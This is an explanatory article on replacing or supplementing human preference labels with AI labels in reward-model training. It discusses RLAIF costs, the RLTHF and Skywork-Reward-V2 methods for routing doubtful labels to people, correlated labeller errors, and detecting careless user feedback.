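In the Google DeepMind experiment, the researchers used a language model's answers in place of people's to test a method. Developers can also train on such answers directly. An AI labeller makes the comparison itself, whereas other uses of a model save human time by, for example, grading answers against a rubric or pointing out errors to a human judge. AI labels cost very little, but some are wrong, so several teams have looked for ways to correct them with a small amount of human work.

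### The price of an AI label

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents, an elevenfold difference. The estimate leaves out some costs, such as training the annotators. The gap has since grown. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert puts a human label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and an AI label at less than one cent. The $10 figure is close to the $13 that a seven-minute comparison costs at professional pay.

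Lee and colleagues at Google had a language model relabel the comparisons that people had made for OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's chatbot. They trained one model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they preferred each model's half the time. In conversations meant to provoke harmful replies, people rated 88% of replies from the model trained on AI labels harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels.

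The AI labeller's choice depended partly on which answer came first. To reduce this bias, the researchers asked every question twice, with the answers in both orders, and averaged the results. They also tried combining human and AI labels, but this worked no better than human labels alone. Whether human labels add anything to AI ones may depend heavily on which comparisons people see.

### Sending people the doubtful labels

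Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way to pick those comparisons at Microsoft. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads a description of the task and some criteria for a good answer, then labels every comparison.
2. A reward model trains on these labels. For each comparison, software subtracts the score of the answer that GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose. The result is the label's margin.
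3. The software sorts the comparisons by margin. A large positive margin means that the label fits the pattern of the other labels. A margin near zero or below means that it conflicts with the pattern, or that the reward model found no pattern to go by.
4. If the margin is strongly negative, the software reverses the label without asking anyone. People label the next most doubtful comparisons.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with safer margins. The process then starts again from the second step.

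Suppose GPT-4o chose answer A, but the reward model scores B two points higher. The margin is −2, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 12% chance that GPT-4o's choice is right. The reward model's scores can contradict a label from its own training data because the model learns what most of the labels have in common instead of memorising each one.

To reduce human labelling further, the researchers ran this process on a random quarter of each dataset. People labelled 4% of that quarter in each round, or 1% of the full dataset, for a total of 6% over six rounds. The final reward model then labelled the full dataset.

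The researchers trained a small language model on the results. The table shows how often its answers beat those of the same model before it had learned from any comparisons.

| Labels used in training | Anthropic's conversations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random comparisons | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on doubtful comparisons | 58.1% | 62.3% |
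| Human labels on every comparison | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The method in the third row used 6% of the human labels for the conversations and 7% for the summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers, because a GPT model might have favoured models trained on GPT-4o's labels. With about 4,000 test questions, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 percentage points. The method's small lead over full human labelling could therefore be due to chance, but it performed about as well.

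The conversation dataset has about 161,000 comparisons. At one minute each, labelling 6% of them would take 161 hours instead of nearly 2,700.

### Where the human answers came from

The "human" answers in this experiment were labels from existing datasets, edited by a reward model, and no new human labels were collected. Xu and colleagues trained the reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that didn't match its prediction, which was 25% of those for conversations and 20% of those for summaries. The edited labels served as the correct answers both for the simulated annotators and for the comparison with full human labelling.

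Each answer in the 6% had therefore already benefited from the other 94%. A developer starting with unlabelled data could not edit answers in this way.

The editing also changes what the accuracy figures mean. On conversations, the method raised accuracy from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6%. But the original human labels matched the edited ones only 75% of the time, so GPT-4o was about as accurate as the original annotators. If annotators in practice made as many mistakes, the software would repeat their wrong answers four times along with the right ones.

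Xu and colleagues argue that the original labels contained many errors because annotators had too much to do, and that they would make fewer mistakes with fewer comparisons. The edited labels produced better models, with a win rate on conversations of 55.7%, compared with 51.0% for the original labels. But careful labelling takes longer, especially when the software has picked out the hardest comparisons. If people spent five minutes on each comparison in their 6%, they would need about 800 hours, and the time saved compared with labelling everything at one minute each would fall from 94% to 70%.

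The method depended on the human answers. In a test with labels from the smaller GPT-4o mini, five rounds without them raised accuracy on conversations only from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% with them. But accuracy reached only 75.8% when the software used the human answers but didn't repeat them or leave out doubtful AI labels. A few thousand corrections can easily have little effect when uncorrected mistakes far outnumber them.

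### Fewer than 20 annotators and 26 million comparisons

The Chinese company Skywork AI collected 40 million already labelled comparisons from public sources and tried to work out which labels to trust (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*). More than 99% of these comparisons included text written by language models.

In a test on an early version of the collection, a reward model trained with 12 million additional unchecked comparisons was no better than one trained on a small starting set.

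The team's solution had two stages. In the first, people labelled some comparisons under a strict protocol, and language models labelled others after reading up to eight similar examples with human labels. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. For each comparison the model got wrong, software found up to eight similar ones to label next. When the model was right with 90% confidence, the software looked for only one.

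After eight such rounds, the second stage needed no more human labels. Two reward models, one trained only on comparisons that people had checked, helped filter the remaining labels, and language models resolved some of the disputed cases. The final training set contained 26 million comparisons.

Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the authors, did the human labeling. Each comparison took 10 seconds to five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The annotators completed 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels at a total cost of $8,000 to $82,000. The final set has more than 200 comparisons for each human label. Liu and colleagues give no average time per comparison, so the annotators could have spent anywhere from a few hundred hours to nearly 10,000.

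The next table compares reward models after the eight rounds of the first stage, by their average score on a set of benchmarks.

| Labels used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public labels, unchecked | 72.2 |
| Labels checked by models alone | 74.2 |
| Labels checked with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected labels after reversal | 83.0 |

Human guidance helped, and it helped more when annotators had more information and better tools. In a separate test, the same annotators checked three similar sets of comparisons. The reward model's score rose by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and language models.

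The annotators had to make the final decision themselves, but for many factual questions a model had already marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Google DeepMind's fact-checking study found that people tend to defer to such verdicts, so some of these human labels may just repeat the model's. The protocol also favoured clear cases and let annotators discard comparisons they couldn't decide, which kept the time per label down but left out many comparisons that depend on taste.

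Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models of 2025 on the whole collection. Newer models might need less human guidance, but the experiment can't show how much less.

### Mistakes that never reach a person

Both methods direct human attention to comparisons that are difficult for a reward model. This works if the AI labeller's mistakes look inconsistent with its other labels.

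Suppose an AI labeller gets 20% of comparisons wrong. If the mistakes are scattered, most will conflict with the general pattern and have low margins, so people will check them. But if the labeller nearly always prefers the longer answer, and the longer answer is worse in 20% of comparisons, the reward model learns to reward length. It then gives the wrong labels large positive margins, so nobody checks them. The software may even reverse the few correct labels that favour a short answer.

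Xu and colleagues guard against this by having the user first check a few of the labels with the largest margins. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 161 of the 161,000 conversations. This is enough for the user to notice if the labeller has misunderstood the task. But if the labeller is wrong about only 1% of these comparisons, the sample will contain one or two errors, which a user could easily dismiss as slips. Liu and colleagues had people check random samples of labels from their second stage, including both labels the software had kept and labels it had reversed. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones.

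An AI labeller also needs to make different mistakes from the model it is training. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug in half its answers. If the labeller picks the right dose 90% of the time, the chatbot will still learn to give the right one. But if the labeller has learned the same wrong dose as the chatbot, it will prefer that dose every time, and the chatbot will learn to give it more often. Two models trained on much the same text may well share such errors.

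Lee and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In one experiment, a model learned from scores given by an exact copy of itself from before the training, and people preferred its new answers to its old ones 66% of the time. This is possible because a model can recognise some of its own poor answers. But it can't correct a false belief this way, and the people in this test judged how helpful the answers were without an answer key.

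### Why agreement with old labels is not accuracy

Researchers often test an AI labeller by how often it matches existing human labels. Lee and colleagues did this, and for summaries they used only comparisons on which the original labellers had been very confident. The score is therefore little evidence of how well the AI labels harder cases, and even on easy ones, a labeller that shares people's mistakes can score as well as a good one.

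Suppose people labelled 1,000 comparisons and got 800 right, and an AI labeller matched their answers on 850. All three columns below fit these numbers.

| | AI right in every disagreement | AI right in half | AI right in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 800 | 725 | 650 |
| Only the AI right | 150 | 75 | 0 |
| Only the person right | 0 | 75 | 150 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 125 | 200 |
| Agreement | 85% | 85% | 85% |
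| Accuracy of the AI | 95% | 80% | 65% |

An AI labeller that copied every human label would agree with people 100% of the time but be correct 80% of the time. Improving agreement beyond a certain point can therefore mean learning people's mistakes.

The problem is worse when the people labelling had help from models. At Skywork AI, language models that had seen similar human-labelled examples matched 93% of the human labels on objective questions, while people working without AI tools matched only 81%. But annotators had used language models to produce the labels in the answer key, so some of the models' advantage may come from model mistakes that ended up in the key.

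To find mistakes that the AI and the old labels share, a developer has to recheck comparisons on which they agree. If experts check a random sample of 300 of these and find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong. At seven minutes per comparison, this takes 35 hours.

### Unpaid labels from users

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. The developer doesn't pay for these labels, and users know what they wanted, while a hired labeller has to guess. But users may click without reading, and the developer can't catch them with test questions or by comparing their labels with other people's, because each user writes their own prompts.

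Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one known to be better than the other. An attentive user should pick the better model's answer more often, while a careless one picks each about half the time. They assume that

P(user picks the better model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2).

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer the better model, and η is the user's attentiveness, which runs from 0 (random clicking) to 1 (full attention). If μ is 74%, a fully attentive user picks the better model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, a half-attentive user in about 31, and one who clicks at random in about 25.

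The software estimates each user's η from their choices and how attentiveness seems to vary among users. As in Dawid and Skene's method, it refines the two estimates in turn, but users don't need to judge the same items. The developer can estimate μ beforehand by having experts label a few dozen comparisons. The software then discards the labels of the least attentive users.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the choices when a user was paying attention, and a coin toss made them otherwise. Discarding the least attentive 20% of users raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version by one to six percentage points in four tests. The cutoff was ideal for one of the two simulated crowds, where exactly 20% of users were careless, but a real developer would not know that share in advance.

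The next table shows how the results depended on the gap between the two models.

| How often attentive users prefer the better model | Win rate, all users | After discarding 20% | With attentiveness known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models were equally good, the method could not identify careless users. A developer therefore has to show people some answers from a weaker model, which is a drawback even if the labels are free.

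All the simulated users had the same taste, because one reward model made their attentive choices. When μ is the same for everyone, the method in effect ranks users by how often they pick the better model. A real user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless, and the developer would lose the labels that show this preference. Attentive users can also be wrong, since people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know. If the better model is more convincing when it is wrong, users who believe its mistakes will look more attentive than users who notice them.
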